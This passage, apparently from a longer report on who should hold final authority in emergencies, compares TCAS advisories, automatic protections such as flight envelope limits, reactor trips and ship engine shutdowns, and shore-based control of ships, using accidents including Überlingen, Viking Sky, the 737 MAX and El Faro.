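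They judged the responses in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react, assumes a normal acceleration after that, and checks whether the aircraft is changing its vertical speed as quickly as it should.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
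| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No measurable response | not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The drop from 34% to 1% comes mostly from advisories to level off, which made up 65% of the total. TCAS often issues them when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned level and another aircraft is flying at the next level. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, and the pilot reacts after five seconds and slows the climb as the standard expects. At eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, and Method A can count this as flying in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses. The claim that a third of pilots do the opposite of what TCAS instructs is therefore misleading.

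Even by Method B, compliance was poor for the advisories that matter most here, the instructions to climb or descend like those issued at Überlingen. After eight seconds, pilots were properly following fewer than a third of the 270 instructions of this kind. The radar showed no response in almost a quarter of these cases, and in about 3% the pilots went the wrong way.

The radar data arrive only about every four seconds, and the software that processes them smooths the vertical speeds. The data don't include pilots' reasons, so we cannot tell how many were obeying a controller, how many had decided that they knew better, and how many were merely slow. It is also unclear how much danger resulted. In close encounters, four aircraft that followed an advisory to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for two that did the opposite. The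 difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on only six cases. Flight recorders would give better evidence, but airlines typically do not share the results of their own checks, according to *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020).

Other estimates, from studies cited by EUROCONTROL, put the share of advisories that pilots did not follow correctly at between 1% and 35%. The lowest figures come from searching incident databases for keywords, which would miss any lapse that nobody described in those words.

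### Why pilots disobey, and Airbus's answer

EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% had experienced a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those pilots admitted not following one. The most common reason was that they could see the other aircraft, which accounted for more than 70% of the advisories that pilots ignored without a valid justification. Pilots volunteered for the survey and relied on memory, so the percentages are rough. But people seldom falsely admit to breaking rules, and the reason they gave is plausible.

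Seeing the other aircraft is less useful than it seems. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and cannot see that the other crew has just been instructed to descend. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, the crew ignored a "descend" advisory because the other aircraft was climbing from below and they thought descending would increase the risk. This judgement is natural, but it overlooks the possibility that the other aircraft is about to change direction.

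Lack of practice probably contributes as well. At one large European short-haul airline, advisories occur about once every 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years.

Airbus's answer is to have the autopilot, when it is on, carry out the climb or descent that the advisory calls for. When the pilot is flying by hand, the display shows how to follow the advisory. European regulators first approved the function in 2009, on the A380. A companion function slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its assigned level, which prevents some level-off advisories.

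When the autopilot flies the advisory, a pilot who does nothing follows it, and has to disconnect the autopilot to refuse it. The pilot can still override the system easily, whereas pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override one that repeatedly pushed the nose down. EUROCONTROL considers automatic flying the only measure available to a crew that could limit the harm when pilots fail to follow an advisory correctly. The radar study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but it does not test EUROCONTROL's view because it did not separate aircraft that had the function from those that lacked it.

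### What carries over to ships

Ships have no equivalent of the messages that make one aircraft climb while the other descends. Programs on two ships can each calculate a sensible manoeuvre from AIS data and still choose actions that cancel out, as the descents of both aircraft did at Überlingen. The two ships in the earlier example would pass about 290 metres apart, and if each halves its speed to let the other go first, they will still pass at that distance, but later.

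COLREG partly coordinates ships' manoeuvres, as the messages between TCAS units do for aircraft. Under its head-on rule, both ships turn to starboard, so their manoeuvres are compatible without any communication. In a crossing situation, though, one ship must give way while the other ordinarily keeps its course and speed. Aircraft have right-of-way rules too, but TCAS does not use them. At Überlingen, the Boeing was approaching from the Tupolev's left and would ordinarily have had to give way. TCAS instead instructed both aircraft to manoeuvre, with the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower.

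A ship's system that worked like this would instruct the stand-on vessel to turn while Rule 17 still required it to hold its course. Its designers could avoid the problem by building COLREG's roles into the system, but the system would then have to determine when the give-way ship had left its turn too late, a point on which navigators disagree. Alternatively, governments could amend COLREG so that a coordinated instruction took precedence over the ordinary duties, as ICAO did for aircraft.

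The argument from time is also weaker at sea. An airliner can reach the required vertical speed about eight seconds after an advisory. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship to travel four and a half times its length ahead while it turns 90 degrees. For a 300-metre ship this is 1,350 metres, or roughly three minutes at 15 knots. Useful advice to such a ship has to come several minutes before the closest approach, when an attentive officer on the bridge still has time to check it. By the time only the machine could react fast enough, a large ship may no longer be able to get out of the way. The case for giving the machine priority is stronger for small, agile craft and for ships with nobody on the bridge.

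Choosing a direction of escape is also harder at sea. Aircraft usually have free space above and below them, so TCAS only has to choose between up and down and then set a rate. A ship must choose a course and a speed on a surface it shares with shoals, channel edges and other ships, and a turn that avoids one vessel may lead towards another. In a busy strait, ships routinely pass at distances that would be alarming on the open sea. A system that kept issuing emergency instructions there would soon lose the officers' trust.

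The machine at sea also cannot detect some craft. TCAS can protect an aircraft from another that has no TCAS, as long as the other has a working transponder that reports its altitude, but many fishing boats, yachts and rowing boats carry no equivalent. BFU's argument that the human has no better basis for a decision fails whenever an officer can see a boat that is missing from the machine's display. Eyesight is also more useful at sea because ships close more slowly, so an officer can watch another ship's bearing for many minutes. The two ships in the example close at 19 knots, compared with about 710 knots for the aircraft at Überlingen.

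A German research project called MTCAS, named after the aircraft system, tried to supply the missing coordination. It developed software that predicts conflicts between ships and proposes compatible manoeuvres, which the officers carry out themselves. A rule like the one in aviation would be justified only if both ships in an encounter had such a system and each received confirmation that the other had accepted its part. Without that confirmation, a master would have only ordinary advice.

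One part of the aviation rule, the restriction on controllers, could work at sea without any of this. While a ship is making an emergency manoeuvre, a port authority or remote operations centre could keep supplying information but refrain from ordering a different course until the ship reports that it is clear.

The aircraft rule also bans manoeuvring opposite to the machine's instruction, and COLREG already has a small version of this ban. Under Rule 17, a power-driven stand-on vessel that decides to act in a crossing situation should, if circumstances allow, not turn to port for a ship on its own port side, because the other ship will probably be turning to starboard, towards it. A company could extend this principle to manoeuvres that two ships have agreed by message. The master could still slow down or hold course instead of following the machine, but should not turn in the direction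 that defeats the other ship's manoeuvre unless there is an immediate danger that the machine has missed. This exception is necessary because SOLAS protects the master's decisions on safety.

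## Automatic protections and who may cancel them

TCAS gives instructions that a pilot has to carry out, but other systems act automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. They pull a fighter aircraft away from the ground, stop an airliner from banking too steeply, drop the control rods into a nuclear reactor or shut down a ship's engine. Engineers call these functions protections. Their designers have already decided that the machine acts first, so the main concern for the person in charge is how hard it is to stop.

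The table runs from the protection that is easiest to cancel to the one that is hardest.

| Protection | Trigger | Action | Who may cancel it, and how | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's soft limits | The pilot banks too steeply or flies too slowly | The controls become heavier | Either pilot, by using more force | Flight data recorder |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft is about to lose its last chance to miss the ground | It rolls upright and pulls up | The pilot, with a switch on the stick | Flight data and cockpit video |
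| Ship's engine shutdown | Oil pressure is too low, or the engine is turning too fast | The engine stops | The ship's officers, if the ship has an override for that shutdown | Engine alarm log and voyage data recorder |
| Airbus's hard limits | The pilot's command would exceed a limit | Computers cap the command | Nobody through the stick, though the crew can switch off units that feed the computers | Flight data recorder |
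| Reactor shutdown | Several sensors show a limit exceeded | The control rods drop | Nobody until it is complete | Plant log and a prompt report to the regulator |

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's remedy is software that continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the escape path comes too close to the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

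The designers made the trigger late on purpose. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. This one acts about a second and a half before recovery becomes impossible. A pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up by then, so the late trigger removes most conflicts between pilot and machine.

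According to Defence Blog, the system works without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. The pilot can therefore still intervene if the map or the navigation data are wrong.

AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one case in which a trainee lost consciousness during a manoeuvre and the aircraft rolled upright and recovered on its own. Such saves are unusually easy to attribute to the system, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull out of a dive. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, but that is an estimate of what it could do. The count of saves does not show how often the system acted when it should not have.

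### Hard and soft limits in airliners

An airliner's flight envelope is the range of speeds, bank angles and loads within which it flies safely. On modern types, computers process the pilot's commands before they reach the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, so they can keep the aircraft inside that range.

Airbus uses hard limits. The computers normally keep the bank angle within 67 degrees and the load within 2.5 times gravity, and prevent the wing from stalling, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The control wheel becomes heavier beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank further.

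Supporters of hard limits point out that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb the wing can produce, without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. Supporters of soft limits reply that no designer can foresee every emergency. Both sides can cite the China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew's recovery loaded the aircraft to around 5 g, twice its design limit, and it landed with a damaged tail and everyone alive. A cap at 2.5 g might have left too little height to pull out of the dive. But the dive began when the aircraft rolled far past any normal bank angle, which a hard limit would have resisted.

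Hard limits are most dangerous when the sensors are wrong. In 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, froze in the same position. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they had to keep pulling on the stick. After consulting technicians on the ground, they switched off one of the units supplying the computers with air data, which disabled the protection. European regulators then required a procedure for doing this on all similar aircraft, but the limit itself stayed the same.

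### Reactor protection

A nuclear plant's protection system is the hardest to interrupt. Separate channels measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. If enough of them, typically two out of four, show that a limit has been exceeded, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. US regulations incorporate IEEE 603, an engineering standard that requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has begun. An operator must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal.

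This rule is easy to defend for control rods, because a half-finished shutdown could leave the reactor in a condition nobody had analysed, while an unnecessary one mostly costs the owner some electricity sales. Stopping a ship's engine, however, can be harmless in open water and disastrous in a channel.

US reactor operators do have another kind of discretion. Each plant's licence sets conditions for running it, and in an emergency those conditions may forbid a step that is needed. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the company may depart from them if it must act at once to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would protect people adequately. Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* that this is the lowest rank that can approve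 a departure, so approval from more senior people may not be needed. For a newer class of licence, the regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition, also let a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve one. The company must also notify the NRC within an hour if it departs from the plant's technical specifications.

These paragraphs let a human break a written rule, but they do not let anyone stop the rods halfway. This makes them closer to Rule 2(b) of COLREG than to an override switch. They are more complete than Rule 2(b) because they specify the rank that must approve and come with a duty to report. They also contain a test for when to act, which the MASS Code lacks for overrides.

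### The blackout on the Viking Sky

A large diesel engine can be wrecked soon after its bearings lose their oil. Ships therefore have an automatic protection that stops the engine if the oil pressure falls too far.

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was carrying 1,374 people through a storm in Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast with many shoals. Its electric propulsion motors drew power from four diesel generators, one of which was out of service with a broken turbocharger. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the oil tanks under the other three held about 3 cubic metres each, roughly half as much as when the ship was new. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil shifted and the suction pipes drew in air.

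Each generator's protection system first sounded an alarm, then slowed the engine, and stopped it if the pressure became critically low. A four-second delay kept brief dips in pressure from stopping the engine.

At 13:37 one generator gave a low-pressure alarm and automatically passed some of its load to the others. The engineer on watch acknowledged the alarm, which cleared within a minute, and took no further action. At 13:45 two of the three generators shut down. When the ship slowed to less than 6 knots, another automatic function retracted the stabilising fins, so the ship rolled more. The engineers restarted one generator at 13:56, but less than three minutes later both running generators stopped and the ship lost propulsion and steering.

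About 1,000 alarms registered in the next ten seconds, and the system did not rank them by importance. The engineers took 14 minutes to start pumping oil into the tanks. Even after the pressure had returned, they had to reset the alarm at the engine before they could start the engine there, and reset it again in the control room before they could run the engine remotely. Some attempts failed because the engineers did not follow the right order. They had practised recovering from blackouts, but never without a standby generator.

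Meanwhile the captain had both anchors dropped, but they did not hold, and the ship drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots. The ship, which had a draught of about 6.5 metres, passed over a rock charted at a depth of 10 metres, in waves several metres high. Getting both propulsion motors working took 39 minutes. By then the ship was within its own length of running aground, and at its average speed it would have drifted that far in less than two minutes. Helicopters evacuated 460 passengers, and nobody died.

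The protections correctly detected that the oil pressure was too low, and they saved the engines as intended. But each one responded only to the oil pressure in its own engine, regardless of whether another engine was still running or how close the rocks were. The same pressure limit and the same four seconds applied whether the ship was losing one generator out of three, which is usually an inconvenience, or its last one in a storm near the shore, which can sink it.

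### When to override an engine shutdown

Suppose the master could have cancelled the last shutdown. Let p be the chance that the engine, running short of oil, would last long enough to get the ship clear. Let q be the chance that, if the engine stopped undamaged, the crew could restart it before the ship ran aground. If nobody can repair a wrecked engine in time, cancelling the shutdown is better for the ship whenever p is greater than q.

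The chance p depends on the engine, but q depends largely on the distance to the rocks. In the 39 minutes that the *Viking Sky* crew needed, a ship drifting at 4 knots covers 2.6 nautical miles. If the rocks were ten miles away, the crew would have plenty of time to restart, and the master should let the engine stop. If they were half a mile away, even a poor chance that the engine would last might be worth taking. The engine's controller does not measure this distance, but the officer on the bridge can read it from the chart. On a ship with several generators, the crew could also risk destroying just one by keeping it running, and save the others.

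The *Viking Sky* accident is weaker evidence for an override than it may seem, because the ship escaped using the engines that the shutdowns had preserved. The engine manufacturer told investigators that even a short loss of oil suction could cause severe damage. Carrying more oil would have been a better remedy than an override. A simulation suggested that the accident would probably not have happened if the crew had filled the tanks to the highest level the manufacturer recommended.

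A ship in a river has less room. In December 1996 the bulk carrier *Bright Field* was passing under the bridges at New Orleans when its main engine shut down because of low oil pressure. The Nautical Institute's *98060 BRIGHT FIELD Allision* describes the ship swinging towards the bank, where there were a shopping mall and moored passenger vessels. It hit the wharf, and 62 people were injured, most of them slightly, as they evacuated nearby buildings and vessels. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Allision of the Liberian Freighter Bright Field with the Poydras Street Wharf* (1998) attributes the accident mainly to the shipping company's poor oversight of engine maintenance. Still, a master in that position has almost no time to restart the engine, so the case for an override is much stronger than it was off Norway.

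International rules allow such overrides but do not always require them. Under regulation 27.5 of SOLAS chapter II-1, engines must stop automatically after failures that could quickly lead to breakdown, serious damage or explosion, such as loss of lubricating oil. Flag states may permit an override. *Automatic shut-off*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, similarly requires the shutdown to be installed. IMO's *Unified Interpretation of SOLAS Regulation II-1/27.5* (2010) adds that the consequences of overriding the shutdown should be "established and documented". Somebody should therefore work out p, or at least how long the engine is likely to last, before the ship sails. The interpretation does not require this information to be on the bridge, where the master would need it.

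Regulation 31 of SOLAS chapter II-1, as adopted by governments, also requires a warning to the bridge, and an opportunity for the officer of the watch to intervene, before a computer program slows or stops the main engine. It makes an exception where intervention would destroy the machinery within a short time, and gives the example of overspeed, when an engine or motor turns dangerously fast. The exception could also cover a complete loss of oil, depending on how long the engine would survive. An earlier draft, which the Nippon Foundation reproduces, did not include the exception.

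Classification societies set more detailed rules. Those of Lloyd's Register, which approved the *Viking Sky*, required both an alarm for a low oil level in the tank and an automatic shutdown for low oil pressure. Class rules often let the crew override some shutdowns, but commonly not the one for overspeed. For ships with unattended engine rooms, SOLAS requires any override of a propulsion shutdown to be protected against accidental use and to show visibly when it is active. The MASS Code's independent override does not clearly cover such shutdowns.

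The *Viking Sky* crew improvised something similar after restoring power. The propellers kept rising out of the water, which made the motors race and could trigger their overspeed protection. At the captain's request, the chief engineer controlled the motors by hand. The protection stayed in place, and an electrician stood beside the controls to reset any shutdown at once.

### A wrong protection and a wrong cancellation

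The Boeing 737 MAX and Three Mile Island accidents show why it is unsafe to give either the machine or the human final authority in every case. The 737 MAX pilots were right to resist an automatic protection that was acting wrongly, while the operators at Three Mile Island cut back one that was working correctly.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. The original version used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and when the pilots moved the tail back with their trim switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. The two crashes killed 346 people.

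Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, but this worked well only if they did it early. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to recognise the fault from its effects. Pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic nose-down trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back with the hand-operated wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

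At Three Mile Island in 1979, cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. About two minutes into the accident, pumps started automatically to inject more. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure in the cooling system. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and concluded that the system held too much water. Their training had warned them never to let the tank fill completely, so less than three minutes after the pumps had started, they shut one down and throttled the other. The core later lost much of its cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

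The reactor's control rods dropped properly, and no operator could have interrupted them. But the operators could take control of the injection pumps once the pumps had started, so the rule about completing a protective action did not save the core.

A simple right to cancel would not have prevented both accidents. The 737 MAX pilots needed an easier way to stop MCAS, while the operators at Three Mile Island needed a reason to keep the emergency water injection running. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once in each event, and never to move the tail further than pilots could counter with the control column. The NRC told operators of similar reactors to keep injecting water for at least 20 minutes in most cases, and to stop only when the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Both remedies rely on measurements that were available during the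 accidents but that MCAS and the operators did not act on.

### What separates good protections from bad ones

An automatic protection needs sensors that are unlikely to fail together. MCAS would have been safer with two sensors, but the Lufthansa A321 had three and still went wrong because two of them froze in the same way. Measuring the same thing in different ways is therefore better than adding copies of one sensor. On a ship, a camera could check a radar contact before the software made an emergency turn.

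False alarms also do harm when no machine acts on them. The *Viking Sky* engineers had stopped trusting their remote oil-level sensors, which often disagreed with hand measurements, and nobody added oil when the low-oil alarms were correct. Someone had lowered the alarm limits, probably to reduce the number of alarms, and a four-hour watch with around 150 alarms was not unusual.

A narrow trigger reduces such alarms, but it can leave people too little time to check what the machine is doing. The F-16's designers could accept this because an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. But shutting down a ship's engine unnecessarily in a harbour could cause the accident the shutdown was supposed to prevent. A machine can act later and with less human checking when a false activation would do less harm.

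The crew also has to notice the action and understand it. On the 737 MAX, large wheels beside the pilots turned whenever MCAS moved the tail, but several other warnings were also drawing their attention. On the *Viking Sky*, red triangles and messages in the relevant displays had shown low oil pressure since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout, but they didn't stand out.

People can cancel an automatic protection only if they know how, have practised it and can still do it late in an emergency. Afterwards, investigators need to know who did what and in which order. On the *Viking Sky*, the automation system's clock was 96 seconds behind the voyage data recorder, and any engineer could change an alarm limit without leaving a record of who had done it or why. Investigators could correct for the time difference but could not recover the missing history of changes.

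The hardest requirement to meet is that the protection should serve the safety of the whole vessel. The F-16 system meets it almost by default, because hitting the ground destroys the aircraft and usually kills the pilot. An engine manufacturer, however, can design protection for an engine without knowing where the ship will be when the engine fails. The shipyard and the owner could add that information. For example, if only one generator were still running, its protection could warn the bridge before shutting it down and wait for an answer as long as the engine's documented limits allowed. If nobody answered in that time, the protection would stop the engine.

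## The view that the shore should prevail

On this view, the shore's decision should stand when the master and staff ashore disagree. The master can see the waves, but someone ashore may be better rested and have a newer forecast and a screen showing every ship in the area. Companies that run remote operations centres favour a version of this view for everyday work, and coastal states insist on it when a damaged ship threatens their waters.

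### The case for the shore

Haagensen (2026), an executive at Ocean Infinity, presents the operators' argument in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. The company oversees several uncrewed surveillance vessels at once from a control centre in the Middle East. Haagensen argues that working ashore reduces fatigue by sparing people repeated travel to and from ships, and lets them consult specialists who are not on board. Haagensen gives no accident figures, and Ocean Infinity sells this kind of operation, but the claims are plausible. A control centre, unlike a ship in mid-ocean, can send a tired operator home and call in another.

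People who watch many ships may also notice a conflict that no single master can see, such as two ships about to turn towards each other to avoid a third.

People ashore face no danger themselves, which could help or harm their judgement. The instinct for self-preservation that Elsayed values is useful while there is still time to avoid a storm. Once the storm has arrived, someone struggling to stand on a dark bridge may think less clearly than someone at a desk.

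An oil spill harms fishermen and residents who had no part in the voyage, so the coastal state claims a say in where a leaking tanker goes. This argument would hold even if the master were better informed than anyone ashore.

The shore's advantages depend on time. Choosing a route around a storm, or a harbour for a damaged ship, can take hours, and people ashore can use that time to gather forecasts and expert advice. In the last minute before a collision, they usually know less than the crew on the bridge. Existing law gives people ashore authority mainly over the slower decisions.

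### Instructions from a vessel traffic service

According to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, some people feared from the start that these services would intrude on the master's responsibility for navigation, and IMO issued its first guidelines in 1985 partly to reassure them. The current guidelines are resolution A.1158(32), from 2021. *Revision of Guideline 1089* (2020), draft guidance from IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, quotes the version then in preparation: "Nothing in these Guidelines changes the Master's ultimate responsibility" for operating the ship.

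How far a message binds the master depends on its type. IMO's standard radio phrases distinguish information, warnings, advice and instructions, and the sender can announce the type before the message. The master decides whether to follow advice. According to IALA, the master is legally obliged to follow an instruction unless he or she sees safety or environmental protection reasons not to.

A master who doubts that the anchor will hold may refuse a port's instruction to anchor, but the standard phrases require the master to report the reason. A master who only wants to save time has to obey. The test depends on the master's own judgement, so the service cannot invalidate the refusal by showing that the anchor would probably have held.

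IMO's previous guidelines, from 1997, added a division of labour that is still useful. An instruction was supposed to specify the result, such as staying out of a channel, and leave the course and engine orders to the master or pilot. This way, the service did not need to know how quickly a particular ship turns.

Governments may make a traffic service compulsory only within their territorial seas, and the services are lightly regulated. Chubb, in *The master's responsibility*, complains that the binding regulation in SOLAS is five lines long and full of escape clauses, while the convention on seafarers' training has about 98,000 words. The light regulation matters because traffic services can contribute to accidents too, as the one at Jebel Ali did before the *Ever Smart* collision.

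### Directions from a coastal state

After an accident, a government can exercise much more control from shore. In the United Kingdom, one official, the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention (SOSREP), makes the final decision in a national maritime emergency, according to HM Coastguard's *What is the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention?*

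The government created the post after the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground off Wales in 1996 and spilled about 72,000 tonnes of oil. Stephan Hennig, SOSREP since 2018, told the marine insurers' association IUMI (2025) that competing local, regional and national interests had delayed decisions during that accident. Ministers can take a decision back from the SOSREP only during the incident, so the official can act quickly without fearing that a minister will do so afterwards.

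The powers come from Schedule 3A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, which Parliament added in 2003. They apply when an actual or imminent accident creates a risk to safety or a risk of pollution. The official may direct the owner, the master, the pilot or a salvor to do almost anything with the ship or its cargo, including moving the ship to a named place or keeping it away from one. If a direction fails or seems unlikely to work, the official may authorise someone else to take control of the ship, or arrange to sink it.

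Disobeying a direction is an offence. A master has a defence if they tried as hard as they could to comply, or reasonably believed that complying would seriously endanger human life. The master has less discretion than under a traffic service's instruction, because the belief must be reasonable and danger to the ship alone is not enough. The government must pay compensation for loss caused by action that was not reasonably necessary.

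International law limits which ships the official can direct. According to the UK government's *UK Powers of Intervention*, the powers extend 12 nautical miles for safety and up to 200 miles for pollution. Under the Act, a foreign ship merely passing through UK waters is generally exempt from directions based on safety, but not from those based on pollution after an accident. The official could therefore order such a ship to a sheltered bay because it might spill oil, but not solely because its crew were in danger.

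The best-known use of the powers involved the container ship *MSC Napoli*. Its hull failed in the English Channel on the morning of 18 January 2007, in waves up to 9 metres high, according to MAIB's *Structural failure of container vessel MSC Napoli and subsequent beaching* (2008). The crew abandoned ship. *The UK Response to the Napoli Incident* describes how salvors attached a tow that evening and set out for the port of Portland, which offered shelter and a heading that put less stress on the hull. Early on 20 January the cracks worsened and the stern began to settle. The SOSREP had the ship beached in Lyme Bay that day, before it could sink in deeper water, where salvage and pollution control would have been much harder.

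The UK P&I Club's *The SOSREP* calls this the post's most notable success. It is good evidence that a single decision-maker can quickly choose where to send a damaged ship, even when people at each possible destination would rather not receive it. But it does not show that people ashore judge better than a master, because the master had already left and nobody on board could disagree.

### Orders from a charterer

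A customer ashore can also give orders. Under a time charter, a company hires a ship and its crew for a set period and tells the master where to go. It pays by the day, so a longer route costs it more.

In 1994 charterers twice ordered the bulk carrier *Hill Harmony* to sail from Vancouver to Japan by the great circle, the shortest route, through the stormy North Pacific. The instructions came from Ocean Routes, a weather-routing firm. Steamship Mutual says the master refused both times because he had met bad weather on that route before. He went further south, and according to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?* the first voyage took about 7.7 days longer.

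Two English courts sided with the shipowners, treating the choice of route as navigation and therefore the master's decision. The House of Lords reversed them in December 2000, for reasons extracted in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001). The arbitrators had found that 360 vessels took the northern route over three months and that this master had no rational justification for avoiding it. Lord Hobhouse held that wanting calm water was not a good reason, because ships are built to sail safely in heavy weather. Without some overriding factor, the choice of an ocean route is a commercial matter for the charterer.

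*Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)* (2000) still leaves the master responsible for safety. A master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear, and in an extreme case must refuse it. But according to the judgment's summary, the master's own perception of danger is not enough to justify refusal. The master needs a good reason that arbitrators will accept later.

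This test is harder to meet than the one in SOLAS V/34-1, which protects decisions necessary in the master's professional judgement. SOLAS bars the charterer from stopping the master, but the charter can make the shipowner pay for the lost days, so a master may be free to refuse a route and still cost their employer a great deal. The same would presumably apply if software had chosen the route, since the contract makes the order binding, whoever or whatever calculated it.

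### Command from a remote operations centre

Traffic services, governments and charterers have to persuade or compel somebody on the ship to act. A remote operations centre can move the rudder directly, so the MASS Code has to specify who commands and who has control.

Paragraph 14.2.1.12 allows the master to be ashore only if nobody is on board. On an uncrewed ship, the person making decisions from shore may therefore be the master. On a crewed ship, the master must be on board, so an operator in the shore centre who disagrees with the bridge may be disagreeing with the person in command.

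Read literally, the rule oddly implies that the master should be on board an uncrewed ship once it picks up survivors from the water, because it is then carrying people. Under Chapter 21 of the Code, a centre is plainly meant to look after such survivors by radio, and a flag state will have to allow for this.

Before taking over command from another master, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. IMO does not specify a time, and experiments with shore operators have only begun to measure how long this takes. The rule suits a planned change of shift, but in an emergency the outgoing master remains responsible until the new one has caught up, even if the outgoing master asked for relief because several ships were in trouble.

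Control of the ship is a separate matter from command. Under paragraph 18.2.5, only one place should be able to exercise control at a time, both the ship and the centre should show where control lies, and control should never be lost during a transfer between them. This rules out the bridge and the centre sending opposite orders to the rudder, but it does not determine which of them should control it. A flag state can also agree to waive the provision.

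In other cases, paragraphs 14.2.1.6 and 14.3.3 call for "clear lines of authority" between people on board and remote operators, which the company must define.

| Conflict | What the Code settles | What the company has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge and the centre both want to steer | Only one place has control at a time | Whether the place in control must hand over on request |
| An operator ashore thinks the master on board is making a mistake | The master is responsible and can intervene | How the operator objects, and whom they can call if the master does not listen |
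| The officer of the watch and an operator disagree while the master is asleep | Lines of authority must be clear | Which of the two prevails until the master wakes |
| Two masters disagree in the middle of a transfer | Only one is responsible at any moment | The exact moment at which responsibility passes |
| A manager wants a master ashore to change course | The company should maintain the master's overriding authority | Who may enter the control room or telephone it during an emergency |

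These lines may have to run between two companies. Paragraph 11.3 allows a separate firm to run the centre under its own safety management system, alongside the shipping company's. An officer on the bridge and an operator ashore might then have different employers and different manuals. Those manuals could name different people to settle a dispute, so the two firms would need to adopt the same protocol word for word.

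Under the Code, a ship should stop taking orders from a shore centre if intruders compromise the centre's security. Paragraph 12.4.3 calls for a separate means of shutting off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state or comes under control from somewhere else. A rule that the shore always prevails would be dangerous here, because the person giving the orders might be an attacker.

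### The loss of El Faro

The strongest case for giving the shore a larger role is the sinking of the American cargo ship *El Faro* on 1 October 2015. According to the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), the 40-year-old ship was on its regular run from Jacksonville, Florida, to San Juan, Puerto Rico, when it sailed into the path of Hurricane Joaquin and sank, killing all 33 people on board.

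Forecasters issued the first marine hurricane warning about three hours before the ship left on the evening of 29 September, but Weener (2018), a member of the NTSB, told Congress that leaving was reasonable because the captain still had several ways to avoid the storm. The next day the captain and the chief mate shifted their course a little to the south. The hurricane strengthened and moved further south than forecast.

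The ship received weather data mainly from a satellite text service and a commercial package called the Bon Voyage System, which drew the storm on a map. Because the package took time to prepare, its storm positions and forecast tracks were six hours behind the text service. The supplier would send newer data on request, but the NTSB found that the ship didn't ask for any on that voyage. The captain relied on the package. A ship making 20 knots covers 120 nautical miles in six hours, so he could be a long way into danger before the map showed it.

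Claims Journal (2017) reports that the captain of El Faro dismissed several requests from his mates for a slower and safer route. During the last night, two of them in turn telephoned him from the bridge to suggest heading south, but the ship kept its course. Investigators concluded from his recorded remarks that he did not know his data were late. *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*, in The Maritime Executive, reports the US Coast Guard's finding that the other officers did not know this either.

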